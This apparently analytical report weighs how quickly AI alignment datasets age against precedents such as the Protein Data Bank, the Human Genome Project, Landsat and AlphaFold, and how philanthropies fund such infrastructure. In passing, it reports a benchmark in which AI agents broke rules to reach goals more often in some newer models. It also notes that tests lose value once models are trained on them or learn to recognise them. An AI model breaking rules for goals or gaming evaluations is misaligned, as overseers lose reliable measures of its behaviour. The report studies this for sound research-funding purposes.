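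Even popular resources can lose their funding. In 2007 the US National Library of Medicine moved millions of dollars from infrastructure grants to research on informatics. Akst reports in *Funding Cuts Threaten Big Data* that at least five widely used databases nearly closed as a result.

*The Invisible Infrastructure* (Proffitt, 2026) describes a broader warning from speakers at a US conference in May 2026. Douaa Mugahid, a data officer at the Harvard School of Public Health, said that about 30% of the public health datasets on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website had been taken down, and that some never returned. Eleanor Howe, a bioinformatics consultant, thought other databases were more likely to go without updates than to disappear. She expected the damage to drug development to become obvious in about five years. Her estimate is a guess, and her work depends on the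 data, but the delay is plausible because a database remains useful for a while after its curators leave.

One speaker, Joseph Flanagan of the investment firm RA Ventures, wanted governments to fund essential databases the way they fund weather services, with stable long-term budgets instead of competitive grants. Others proposed international agreements under which several countries would keep copies. During the funding cuts of 2025, so many scientists had already tried to download copies at once that they overloaded some of the databases. Copies protect against deletion, but someone still has to pay the curators who correct errors and add new data.

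## Fixed targets, moving targets and the time available

A protein database stays useful for a while after its curators leave, because the proteins don't change, but a catalogue of the faults in leading AI models could be out of date within a year, however good its curators are. This is why a fixed target is one of the seven candidate conditions for high returns.

### What counts as a fixed target

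A target is fixed if researchers' measurements of it stay true and useful while others build and use the infrastructure. Three things can change in that time: the object itself, the question researchers ask about it, and the technique they use to answer it.

| Target | Object | Question | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protein | Hardly changes in a human lifetime | Has moved from single chains to complexes and drug binding | Has changed several times |
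| A galaxy | Hardly changes in a human lifetime | Changes often | Improves with each telescope |
| The climate | Changes over decades, under constant physical laws | Has moved from global averages towards regional detail | New models replace old ones every few years |
| Influenza strains | Change every year | Stays much the same: which strains will spread next season? | Changes slowly |
| A frontier AI model | Each version can stay the same, but companies replace it within months | Changes as models gain abilities | Changes with the models |

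Old data usually remain useful when a new technique arrives. Deep learning, for example, made X-ray structures from the 1980s more valuable. Old data are less useful for a new question if nobody recorded the information needed to answer it. When the object of study changes, the data describe how it used to be, which may still be useful. Climate scientists can test any new model against temperatures from the 1980s because the same physics applied then.

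Shared infrastructure can work for a moving target such as influenza. Laboratories around the world collect virus samples all year, and the World Health Organization uses them to recommend vaccine strains twice a year, once for each hemisphere. Manufacturers then need about six months to make the vaccine, and the virus can change in the meantime. This happened before the northern winter of 2014–15, and the vaccine worked poorly against the main strain. The network of laboratories is the lasting asset, since each list of strains is soon out of date.

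An AI model is an unusual case because a copy of its weights never changes. Anyone who keeps an open-weight model can repeat an old experiment exactly, but the result may be of little interest once people are using a newer model. Experiments on models that companies host on their own servers are harder to repeat because the companies can update the models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, recommends recording the access date, the model version, the settings, and whether the result held after the company updated the model.

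AI developers can also react to a measurement by training their next model to pass a published test, whereas protein structures don't change in response to CASP. The meaning of "safe" can shift too. One benchmark developer interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) said that people expect different things of a model once their community uses it widely.

### What ageing does to the value

A simple model shows how much this matters:

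present value = B × exp(−rL) × (1 − exp(−(r + d)(T − L))) ÷ (r + d)

B is the yearly benefit when the infrastructure is new, L is the number of years it takes to build, and r is the discount rate. The infrastructure loses its usefulness at rate d, and T is the number of years until the results stop mattering. The term exp(−rL) discounts the benefit for the wait before opening, and the rest adds up the shrinking yearly benefit from opening until T.

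The following examples use B = 10 (say, £10 million a year) and r = 0.03. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates. A dataset loses half its usefulness in 35 years if d = 0.02, and in about eight months if d = 1.

| Dataset | d | L | T | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages slowly, long period of use | 0.02 | 5 | 50 | 154 |
| Ages slowly, short deadline | 0.02 | 1 | 5 | 35 |
| Ages quickly, short deadline | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9.3 |
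| Ages quickly from the design stage, short deadline | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3.4 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a dataset about particular AI models. The team chooses which models and behaviours to cover before it starts building, so the dataset is already a year old when it opens. If building took two years instead of one, the value would fall to 1.2. The dataset in the first row would lose only about a tenth of its value if it aged from the design stage.

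The deadline hardly matters for the dataset in the third row. Extending T from 5 to 50 years raises its value only from 9.3 to 9.4, because almost all the benefit comes in the first few years. So a funder who doubts that powerful AI is close still has reason to worry about the dataset ageing.

### How long earlier infrastructure took to pay off

The model assumes that the full benefit starts on opening day. Most of the well-known precedents took much longer:

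| Infrastructure | Start | Main benefit | Payoff lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | 1971, archive opened | 2020, AlphaFold 2 | 49 years |
| CASP | 1994, first round | 2020, AlphaFold 2 | 26 years |
| Large Hadron Collider | 1993, first spending | 2012, Higgs boson | 19 years |
| Human Genome Project | 1990, official start | 2003, finished sequence | 13 years |
| ImageNet | 2009, publication | 2012, AlexNet | 3 years |

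These figures depend on the dates chosen. The genome project's 13 years end with the finished sequence, but most of the medical uses came later. Drug companies, on the other hand, were using the Protein Data Bank before the end of its 49 years.

Much of the wait was also for complementary inputs, such as computing power and better methods, which were nearly ready when ImageNet appeared. An alignment dataset could pay off as quickly as ImageNet did if its users already had methods to test on it. But every project in the table succeeded, so a funder can use the lags to judge how long a success might take but not how likely it is.

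### How fast AI is changing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely used measure of their progress in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's staff estimate how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people need. The agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

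*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double ten times in three years, the shortest lag in the table, and models could do tasks about 1,000 times as long. A collection of the mistakes that models make on one-day tasks might then be little help in overseeing a model that can work alone on a project lasting years.

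When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal numbers of doublings don't always represent equal progress.

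A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected length was 33 times what OpenAI's data implied and 41 times what Google's implied. Naam also found that between June and October, task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than projected.

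This is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI. But it weakens the case for rapid ageing less than it might seem to, because even if the true doubling time were three times as long, task lengths would still grow tenfold in three years.

METR's tests are a more direct example of ageing. METR published its method in March 2025. The following January it had to enlarge the task set because the latest models could do nearly all of it (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the new set. In November it added longer and more open-ended tasks.

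### When results are needed

The deadline T is harder to estimate than the pace of change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this level as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also think companies are not on track to align such a system. If both judgements are right, infrastructure that opens in 2028 would miss the period when it was most needed.

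These forecasts change quickly. In August, the most bullish forecaster gave a 50% chance of that milestone before 2029. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to automate coding at an AI company, or whether any finite horizon would be. In April, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

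The main reason for November's change was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

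Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, close to her original prediction, though on a different set of tasks.

A short deadline is a reason to spend soon. Even in 2022, Cook and Corlouer concluded from a model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were then spending at most 3%. But the project that will be finished soonest isn't always the best one to fund. Suppose a funder thinks T is equally likely to be 2 or 15 years. A dataset that takes one year to build and ages quickly (d = 1) has an expected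 value of about 8. One that takes five years and ages slowly (d = 0.02) is worth nothing if T is 2 and about 68 if T is 15, so its expected value is about 34.

The quick dataset would be the better choice only if its benefits mattered roughly ten times as much in the short case. Some funders believe they would, because they expect to have little other safety research to rely on if powerful AI arrives soon. The comparison also assumes that someone can find alignment data that stay useful for as long as protein structures do, which is far from certain.

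### Renewing the infrastructure

Advocates of alignment infrastructure can reply that the means of producing data can remain useful after the data become outdated. METR's January update supports this. METR kept the same basic method and dropped only 15 of its 170 original tasks, while revising 53 and adding 73. It also replaced its own testing software with the shared tool Inspect. In a comparison of five models on the old tasks, switching software made a fairly small difference to the results.

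Renewal still takes skilled people. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and it has skipped some important releases because it lacked the capacity. It had measured how long humans took for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, and estimated the rest.

Renewing a test also makes old and new results harder to compare. METR's new tasks raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR re-measured only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. An alignment funder could avoid part of this problem by paying to preserve old models along with the tests.

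Few developers of safety benchmarks seem to do this kind of maintenance. Those interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* knew that their tests would become less valid, but most had not updated them since publication and had no plans to.

The same formula gives a rough value for renewal. If regular updates kept the dataset in the third row as useful as when it was new, its value would rise from 9.3 to about 37, before the cost of the updates. The updates would be worth funding if they cost up to about 7.5 a year, or three quarters of the yearly benefit. For the Protein Data Bank, preserving the data costs about 1% as much as producing them. A funder of alignment infrastructure might have to expect to spend most of the money on upkeep instead.

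### Findings that might last

Renewal would matter less if some properties stayed the same from one generation of AI models to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) provides some evidence against this. Its developers ran the same 40 scenarios on older and newer models from nine product families and measured how often each model broke a rule to reach a goal. The rate fell in five families and rose in four. The largest increases were 23 percentage points for Grok and 15 for GPT, both too large for chance alone to explain.

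A good result for one model is therefore a poor guide to its successor. But the scenarios were still useful, because they could detect the change. A test may remain useful after its results are out of date, at least until developers train on it or models learn to recognise it.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) finds no fixed rate at which all evidence about AI loses its value, and suggests that findings about people, institutions and ways of working may outlast findings about a particular model. For example, a study of why human reviewers miss a hidden fault in code might stay relevant for years. This is plausible but unproven, since the reviewers' behaviour could change with the quality of the AI's code.

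### Building faster with AI

AI could also shorten building time. It already writes much of the code that such projects need, including practically all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data. Deciding what to build seems harder to automate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

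If AI halved the time needed to build the dataset in the last row to six months, the dataset's value would rise from 3.4 to 5.7. But AI also speeds up the development of new models. If the dataset also aged twice as fast, its value would instead fall to 1.8, because it would be as out of date when it opened as it would be after a one-year build, and would then lose its remaining usefulness twice as quickly.

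## Who captured the returns: the Human Genome Project and other public data

An alignment dataset that opens on time and stays up to date could still do more for companies that build powerful AI than for people trying to make it safe. Total return is what everyone gains from infrastructure, minus its cost. Capture of returns concerns which people or firms end up with those gains. A funder with a single purpose needs to know both:

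value to the funder = sum over all groups of (gain to the group × weight the funder gives that gain) − cost

Suppose a dataset costs £10 million and brings £10 million of benefits to safety research and £40 million of profit to AI companies. A government that counts both equally is £40 million better off. A funder who cares only about safety ignores the profit and breaks even. If that funder also thinks each pound of profit brings 10p of harm from more powerful AI, they count a net loss of £4 million.

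### The Human Genome Project and the Bermuda rule

The Human Genome Project set out to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA, a process called sequencing. It also covered well-studied organisms, including baker's yeast, the fruit fly and the mouse. The project began in 1990 with a planned cost of $3 billion over 15 years. Researchers at 20 universities and research centres in six countries did the work.

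According to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the draft that the Human Genome Project announced in June 2000 covered 90% of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps. The version it announced in April 2003, two years ahead of schedule, covered 92% and had fewer than 400 gaps. Another group filled in the rest in 2022. The annual US budgets in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* total about $3.8 billion for 1988 to 2003, not counting construction or other countries' spending.

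Before the project, successful biologists kept their data to themselves for as long as they could, as David Haussler recalls in the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*. In 1991 the project's US funders called for laboratories to release data within six months. In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would put new human sequence in public databases every day, in practice within 24 hours.

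*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of daily data release to biologists who studied a nematode worm and had long shared unfinished data to catch errors and coordinate their work. In the genome project, daily release also addressed a fear that gene patents would hold back research.

Some of the project's scientists worried that early release would spread poor data, and Germany, France and Japan had policies that favoured commercial use. HUGO's *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting* (1996) acknowledged that legal constraints might make the early-release rule difficult for some centres. But the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so countries that wanted to stay in the project had to make exceptions to their policies. American laboratories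 that broke the rule could expect it to hurt their next grant application. An alignment funder can't put the same pressure on AI companies, because they don't depend on its grants.

The rule also affected who got scientific credit. Anyone could analyse a sequence the day after a laboratory produced it, and perhaps publish before that laboratory did. Between 1998 and 2003 the project's leaders revised the rule several times to protect the laboratories' chance to publish their own analyses.

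In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome within three years. It had $300 million of private funding, according to miniPCR's *The Human Genome Project*, a teaching resource. The public project then moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003 and added an early draft to its plans. Many observers attributed the change to Celera. Both projects published their drafts in February 2001, and Celera stopped sequencing.

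Researchers benefited quickly because they could use each piece of sequence almost as soon as it existed. The project also greatly improved the standard sequencing method. The cost of sequencing one human genome fell from around $100 million in 2001 to around $1,000 by the mid-2010s, although most of that fall came from newer methods that companies developed.

Treatments took longer. When President Clinton celebrated the draft genome in June 2000, he predicted a revolution in the treatment of most human diseases. By 2009 only 6% of genes featured in any diagnostic test, and a test is much easier to develop than a drug. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Economic Benefits* reports that Battelle, the source of the 141 to 1 ratio, still described large-scale medical benefits as at an early stage.

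### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera's draft included genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them free for non-commercial research, but users had to agree not to pass them on. A company that wanted to sell a product based on one of these genes had to negotiate a licence. Celera protected the data through contracts rather than patents, and the protection for each gene ended when the public project sequenced it in 2002 or 2003.

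Celera also sold access to its data. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year, and universities between $7,500 and $15,000 per laboratory. The drug companies knew the same data would be free within about two years, but Venter said they "didn't want to wait for it".

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how much the restrictions held back later work. She compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had controlled with 2,851 others sequenced in 2001. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each linking them to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3% of Celera's genes featured in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

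These gaps exaggerate the effect, because part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease. That left Celera with less promising genes on average, and scientists had written less about them before 2001. Adjusting for earlier papers and for each gene's position in the genome cut the gap in papers from 0.88 to 0.26 and the gap in diagnostic tests from 2.3 to 1.3 percentage points.

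Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time. After a gene left Celera's control, it attracted about 0.11 more papers a year than it otherwise would have, a large increase when the average gene had only 0.24. The increase came in the first year and lasted, so scientists don't seem to have just held back finished papers until the restrictions ended.

She then compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it sequenced in 2003. Earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict the year it was sequenced. The two groups soon attracted papers at a similar rate, but scientists had linked a smaller share of the 2003 genes to a trait, even tentatively, and that gap persisted. The results are consistent with an extra year of restriction causing a permanent one-year delay.

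Williams puts the overall loss at 20 to 30%, but her individual estimates vary more widely. With the fullest adjustments, the loss was about 12% for papers, 22% for diagnostic tests and 28% for tentative links. When she follows genes over time, the estimated loss for papers is 45%. The absolute numbers are small. She calculates from the unadjusted gap that the restrictions prevented about 40 diagnostic tests, while the adjusted gap implies about 22.

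Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, in which case these figures overstate the fall in total research. Williams accepts this but points out that the restrictions still do harm if they push scientists towards less valuable projects.

She compares what happened with a world in which Celera sequenced the genes and the sequences were free from the start, for instance because a government had bought out the company's rights. She doesn't claim that the world would have been better off without Celera. Without it, the public would have had no sequence for these genes until 2002 or later, and perhaps much later if competition did speed up the public project.

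The most useful finding for other funders may be that research fell even though academics could use the data free. Restrictions can therefore discourage people the owner never meant to exclude. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether the terms let her share the data with her own graduate students. Companies had to describe their idea to Celera to get a licence, and Celera was developing genetic products itself and might copy it.

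### Landsat and the gold companies

Open data can also change which companies succeed. NASA's Landsat satellites produced public images of the Earth's surface, intended mainly for agriculture. Mining companies found that the images showed large geological features, which helped them decide where to look for gold.

Landsat was supposed to cover the whole planet, but cloud and technical failures left gaps that took up to a decade to fill. In *The Private Impact of Public Data*, Nagaraj (2022) treated these gaps as a natural experiment, since nobody chose them with gold in mind. He compared how the number of major gold discoveries changed in places that had usable images and in places that did not yet have them. As a check, he used cloudiness to predict when Landsat would map each place. Mapping nearly doubled the rate of major discoveries, and new entrants' share rose from about 10% to 25%.

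An earlier draft, *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj, 2015), divides the Earth into 9,493 blocks and estimates a gain of about $17 million per mapped block over 15 years. That figure is the rough value of the gold before subtracting companies' exploration and mining costs. Some of the gain may also have come at the expense of unmapped places, if companies moved their exploration to places with images.

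Nagaraj found that small companies' discoveries rose by a factor of 5.8 and large companies' by a factor of 1.7, but the large companies started from a much higher base. If large companies made 90 of every 100 discoveries beforehand, they would have made 153 afterwards, while small companies would have gone from 10 to 58. Large companies would then have captured 57% of the additional discoveries.

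Small companies gained so much partly because they had lacked maps, while large ones could already pay for aerial surveys. But where property rights were weak or regulation was uncertain, the images helped only large companies.

### From public proteins to Isomorphic Labs

The Protein Data Bank is as open to companies as it is to academics. John Jumper, who led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, called public data "essential" to it, according to EMBL's *AlphaFold uses open data and AI to discover the 3D protein universe*. In 2021 Google's parent company, Alphabet, set up Isomorphic Labs to turn the technology into drugs. The two companies have since shared less with each new system:

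| System | What outsiders received |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | The code and the trained model, plus a free database of more than 200 million predicted structures |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | At first a website with a daily limit, for non-commercial use only; later the model itself, for approved non-commercial uses |
| IsoDDE (2026) | A 27-page report on its performance, with little about how it works |

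AlphaFold 2 was a substantial gift. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 3 million researchers have used the AlphaFold database, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries.

The release of AlphaFold 3 caused a dispute. AlphaFold 3 can predict how proteins interact with other molecules, including possible drugs, but the public website only accepted molecules from a fixed list. Meanwhile, Isomorphic was using the system with drug companies, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that *Nature* had published the work without its code. One of them had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli said the company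 had to balance scientists' access against Alphabet's wish to discover drugs commercially, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

IsoDDE predicts, among other things, how tightly a possible drug will bind to a protein. Isomorphic says its data strategy combines public data, synthetic data and data it will try to license. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’* quotes Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the open rival Boltz-2, as doubting that private data were essential to IsoDDE's results. If he is right, public data still support much of the company's lead, but competitors can use the same data to catch up.

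Investors expect large profits. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion, bringing its total to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). This money is investment, not earnings, and none of the company's drugs had yet entered clinical trials. The UK Sovereign AI Fund is one of the investors, so British taxpayers have a small stake.

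ImageNet's benefits also went largely to big companies. Google bought the start-up that AlexNet's three creators had formed. A Google team won the ImageNet contest in 2014, and a Microsoft team won it in 2015. These companies published many of their network designs, and Google and Facebook released TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software for building neural networks that many academics now use. Releasing the software also helped the companies, because future employees learned to use their tools. The companies kept much of the computing power and private data to themselves.

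### Are contributors underpaid?

One view is that private profit from public data is what the funders wanted. The official aim of the Bermuda rule was to encourage research and development and maximise the benefit to society, and companies turn research into products. When a company uses a protein structure, others can still use it. IPKat's *AlphaFold* (2024) notes that AlphaFold also required a large private investment, on which Google wants a return. Since anyone can download the same public data, a company can in principle charge only for what it adds.

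The opposing view is that taxpayers pay twice, first for the data and then for an expensive patented drug, while the people who produced the data get little. Drug companies have also kept thousands of protein structures private while using the public ones for free. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* describes a group of companies that planned to combine their private structures with more than 200,000 public ones to train their own model.

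Williams's study is a good reason not to charge for access or attach complicated conditions, because both would probably reduce useful research. The case for asking companies to help with upkeep is stronger. CASP nearly closed for lack of about $640,000 a year, and 0.1% of Isomorphic's latest funding round would cover that for nearly eight years. Governments can also recover some of the gains without making the data less open, through taxes or by buying shares, as the UK has done.

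### Capability spillover

For alignment, who uses the infrastructure matters more than whether they pay, because some users may use it to make AI systems more powerful. Suppose a funder publishes 10,000 examples of AI agents going wrong on long tasks. A university group could use them to test a method for catching such failures. A large company could do the same, but could also train its next model on the examples so that it completes more of the tasks. The new model might make fewer dangerous mistakes, but it would also be able to do more without supervision.

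Private capture and capability spillover can each occur without the other. If a company uses the examples only to make its existing products safer and earns more as a result, it has captured the return, but the funder has also got what it paid for. A university could cause spillover without earning anything by publishing a training method that makes every company's models more powerful.

Large companies are the most likely source of spillover because they have the most computing power. Landsat's images gave small mining companies something they had lacked, but open alignment data would not give a university the computing power to train a leading model. Wankowicz and colleagues similarly complained that the cost of training models in biology was leaving potential breakthroughs to for-profit companies. Shared infrastructure that includes computing time would therefore narrow the gap more than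 a free dataset would.

A funder could restrict access instead, but Celera's history suggests that this would reduce the benefits of the research. Suppose open release would bring 100 units of safety benefit and 30 units of harm from spillover. If restrictions cut the safety benefit by a quarter, roughly the middle of Williams's range, they would have to prevent 25 of the 30 units of harm to be worthwhile. If the harm were 100 units, preventing a quarter of it would be enough. Genes are very different from AI models, so the one-quarter loss of benefit is only a starting guess. Shutting out the leading companies altogether could reduce the benefit far more, because they decide which safety methods go into the most powerful models.

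Another option is to give independent safety researchers a head start, much as telescope teams get exclusive use of new data. Celera's customers paid millions for a lead of up to two years, so even a short one can be valuable. But if a dataset about AI models loses half its usefulness every eight months, the companies would still get about 59% of its original usefulness after a six-month wait, both for their safety work and for building stronger systems.

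## Philanthropies and focused research organizations

Restrictions and head starts are terms that a funder can set, and private funders can set them more freely than governments can. A philanthropy can make a large grant without a vote in a legislature, renew it for decades, or end it when its founder's interests change. Four philanthropies have paid for well-known scientific infrastructure:

| Funder | Infrastructure | Money and terms |
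|---|---|---|
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | Sloan Digital Sky Survey | About $60 million in 16 grants (in 2016 dollars), covering 20 to 25% of the cost of each phase |
| Wellcome Trust | The Sanger Centre, which sequenced about a third of the human genome | £205 million, after an increase of £110 million in 1998 |
| Howard Hughes Medical Institute | Janelia, a campus in Virginia that develops microscopes and maps insect brains | About $500 million to build, with running costs from the institute's endowment |
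| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) | Cell atlases, which record the active genes in individual cells, and scientific software | $68 million over three years for cell atlas teams and $5 million in first software grants, both in 2019 |

### First money and steady money

Sloan joined the sky survey in 1992, when astronomers still used photographic plates for such surveys. The team wanted to use digital cameras and needed $25 million for the first phase. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Taking to the Stars* reports that Sloan gave $8 million of this over three to four years. Sloan had no other astronomy projects and might not have joined if this one had cost ten times as much.

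In the early years, the camera sometimes failed, the telescope needed new technology, and costs and delays grew. Sloan kept funding the project but made the team reapply for each phase, roughly every five years. For the fifth phase, the astronomers planned for nearly a year, wrote a proposal of almost 200 pages, and answered more than 50 pages of comments from 12 outside reviewers. Sloan then approved $16 million in 2017 for observations due to start in 2020, which left time to build the hardware.

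These reviews helped the survey adapt. When newer telescopes were about to take better images, the team switched entirely to spectroscopy, which splits light into its wavelengths to show what an object is made of and how fast it is moving. CASP also had to apply for renewal, but as an ordinary research project. Governments can provide steady funding too, as the US Department of Energy did for the first climate model comparison.

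Wellcome's most important contribution may have been its speed. When Celera began competing to sequence the human genome in May 1998, some American politicians asked why taxpayers should keep paying for the public project. Within days, Wellcome more than doubled its commitment to the Sanger Centre so that it could aim to sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. This made it much harder to argue that the public project should give way to Celera.

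Janelia opened in 2006 and kept a team of biologists and engineers working on the fruit fly's brain for more than a decade, far longer than a typical research grant. In 2020 the team and Google published a wiring diagram of about 25,000 neurons. In 2024 a group led from Princeton, with support from the US government, used images of an entire fly brain that Janelia had released to produce a diagram of about 140,000 neurons. Visiting researchers can also use some of Janelia's newest microscopes for free before companies sell them. These outputs are substantial, but they don't show whether the same money would have achieved more elsewhere.

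### When a funder changes course

CZI shows that a philanthropy is also free to change its priorities. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and his wife Priscilla Chan founded it to work on education, science and local causes. In November 2025 they combined its scientific work under the name Biohub and absorbed EvolutionaryScale, an AI research company, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025). Zuckerberg and Chan wrote in *An update from our founders* that Biohub would receive the "vast majority" of their resources.

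Lake (2026), in *The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative cut 70 jobs*, reports that CZI laid off about 8% of its staff as it moved further away from education, housing and criminal justice. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan had given $4 billion to basic science since 2016, and CZI's annual operating budget is now about $1 billion. The change benefited science but deprived other causes of a major donor. The Primary School, which Chan had co-founded for low-income families in California, announced in 2025 that it would close in 2026.

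Future funding for scientific software is less clear. CZI's first software grants lasted only a year and helped maintain packages such as NumPy, which scientists in almost every field use for calculations. The founders say their other philanthropy will continue, but their statement emphasises tools and data from Biohub's own laboratories, so volunteers who maintain software elsewhere can't base long-term plans on it.

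Sloan protected its survey against this risk by never paying for most of it. *20th anniversary of first light for SDSS telescope* reports that the US Department of Energy contributed about 5% and that more than 50 universities and research institutions contributed the rest. Each university typically pays $1 million over five years, or about $10,000 a year for each participant. In return, members help run the survey and see the data early. If Sloan left, the survey would lose about a quarter of its income but might survive.

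A foundation's departure could still cause trouble for a project that carries its name. Other philanthropies have been harder to recruit for a survey already named after Sloan. Evan Michelson, a programme director at Sloan, told the Science Philanthropy Alliance that a foundation that puts its name on a project should be ready either to support the project for a long time or to let it change its name.

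Users can sometimes take over the funding after a funder leaves, but the data may become less open. When the US National Science Foundation (NSF) phased out its support for a database on *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that many biologists study, the database's staff set up a non-profit and began charging for subscriptions. They still release the data to everyone, but only after a year.

### Openness as a condition

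Astronomers had often treated data as the property of whoever collected them. Jim Gunn, who conceived the Sloan survey, proposed releasing its data to everyone after a year, which was one reason the Sloan Foundation wanted to fund it. The foundation made openness a requirement. Michael Blanton, who directed the survey's fourth phase, said the foundation had turned open data and diversity from "nice-to-haves" into "got-to-haves". Scientists with no formal connection to the survey have written about 80% of the papers that use its data.

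In April 2026, Biohub put $500 million into the Virtual Biology Initiative, which will measure how cells respond to a wide range of changes and use the results to train AI models. Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs have since joined. Companies that pay for data can work with the data privately for a time before Biohub makes the data public, according to *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, an October 2026 Reuters report published by KSL. Data from the government-funded work will be released without this delay.

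Sloan also gives its members early access to data, but this helps universities publish first, whereas a drug company with early access to cell data might get a patent. A similar exclusive period for alignment data would give AI companies the head start that a safety funder might prefer to give independent researchers. Biohub's arrangement could still be worthwhile if the companies' money produced data that nobody else would have paid for.

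### Leverage and credit

Philanthropies often say that their money brings in more from others, an effect they call leverage:

leverage = money that others add because of the gift ÷ size of the gift

It is difficult to tell how much of the other funders' money was committed because of Biohub. The announced total for the Virtual Biology Initiative is $1.8 billion, or $2.60 from others for each dollar from Biohub. But this includes more than $500 million that the US government had already spent on datasets, which Biohub will standardise. The new money from others is about $800 million, made up of $300 million from the three companies and $500 million from the Department of Energy over five years. Counting only new money, others are contributing $1.60 for each dollar from Biohub. If half the department's money would have gone to similar work anyway, the figure would be $1.10.

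Private funding for telescopes has had mixed results. Inside Philanthropy's *In a New Golden Age of Astronomy, Millions to Map the Universe* notes that Bill Gates and the software developer Charles Simonyi supported what is now the Rubin Observatory before the US government committed far more. The Moore Foundation pledged $250 million to the Thirty Meter Telescope in Hawaii, but protests stopped construction, and in 2025 NSF chose to advance only a rival telescope to the final design stage. Early private money can pay for designs and show that a project is serious, but it doesn't oblige a government to fund the project.

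Credit for the Sloan survey is just as hard to divide. Its scientific output was large, but the Sloan Foundation paid for only a quarter of the survey, and astronomers supplied the plan. Without the foundation's $8 million, the survey would probably have started later or been smaller. Digital surveys with public data would still have existed, because NASA and NSF paid for 2MASS, an infrared survey that began observing in 1997. A fair estimate of the foundation's return would count the extra discoveries astronomers made because they had this particular survey when they did, and nobody has made that estimate.

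The Science Philanthropy Alliance, which encourages private giving to science, published the survey's history as a "success story". Survivorship bias applies here too, so these four cases show what philanthropy can do but not how often it works.

### What a focused research organization is

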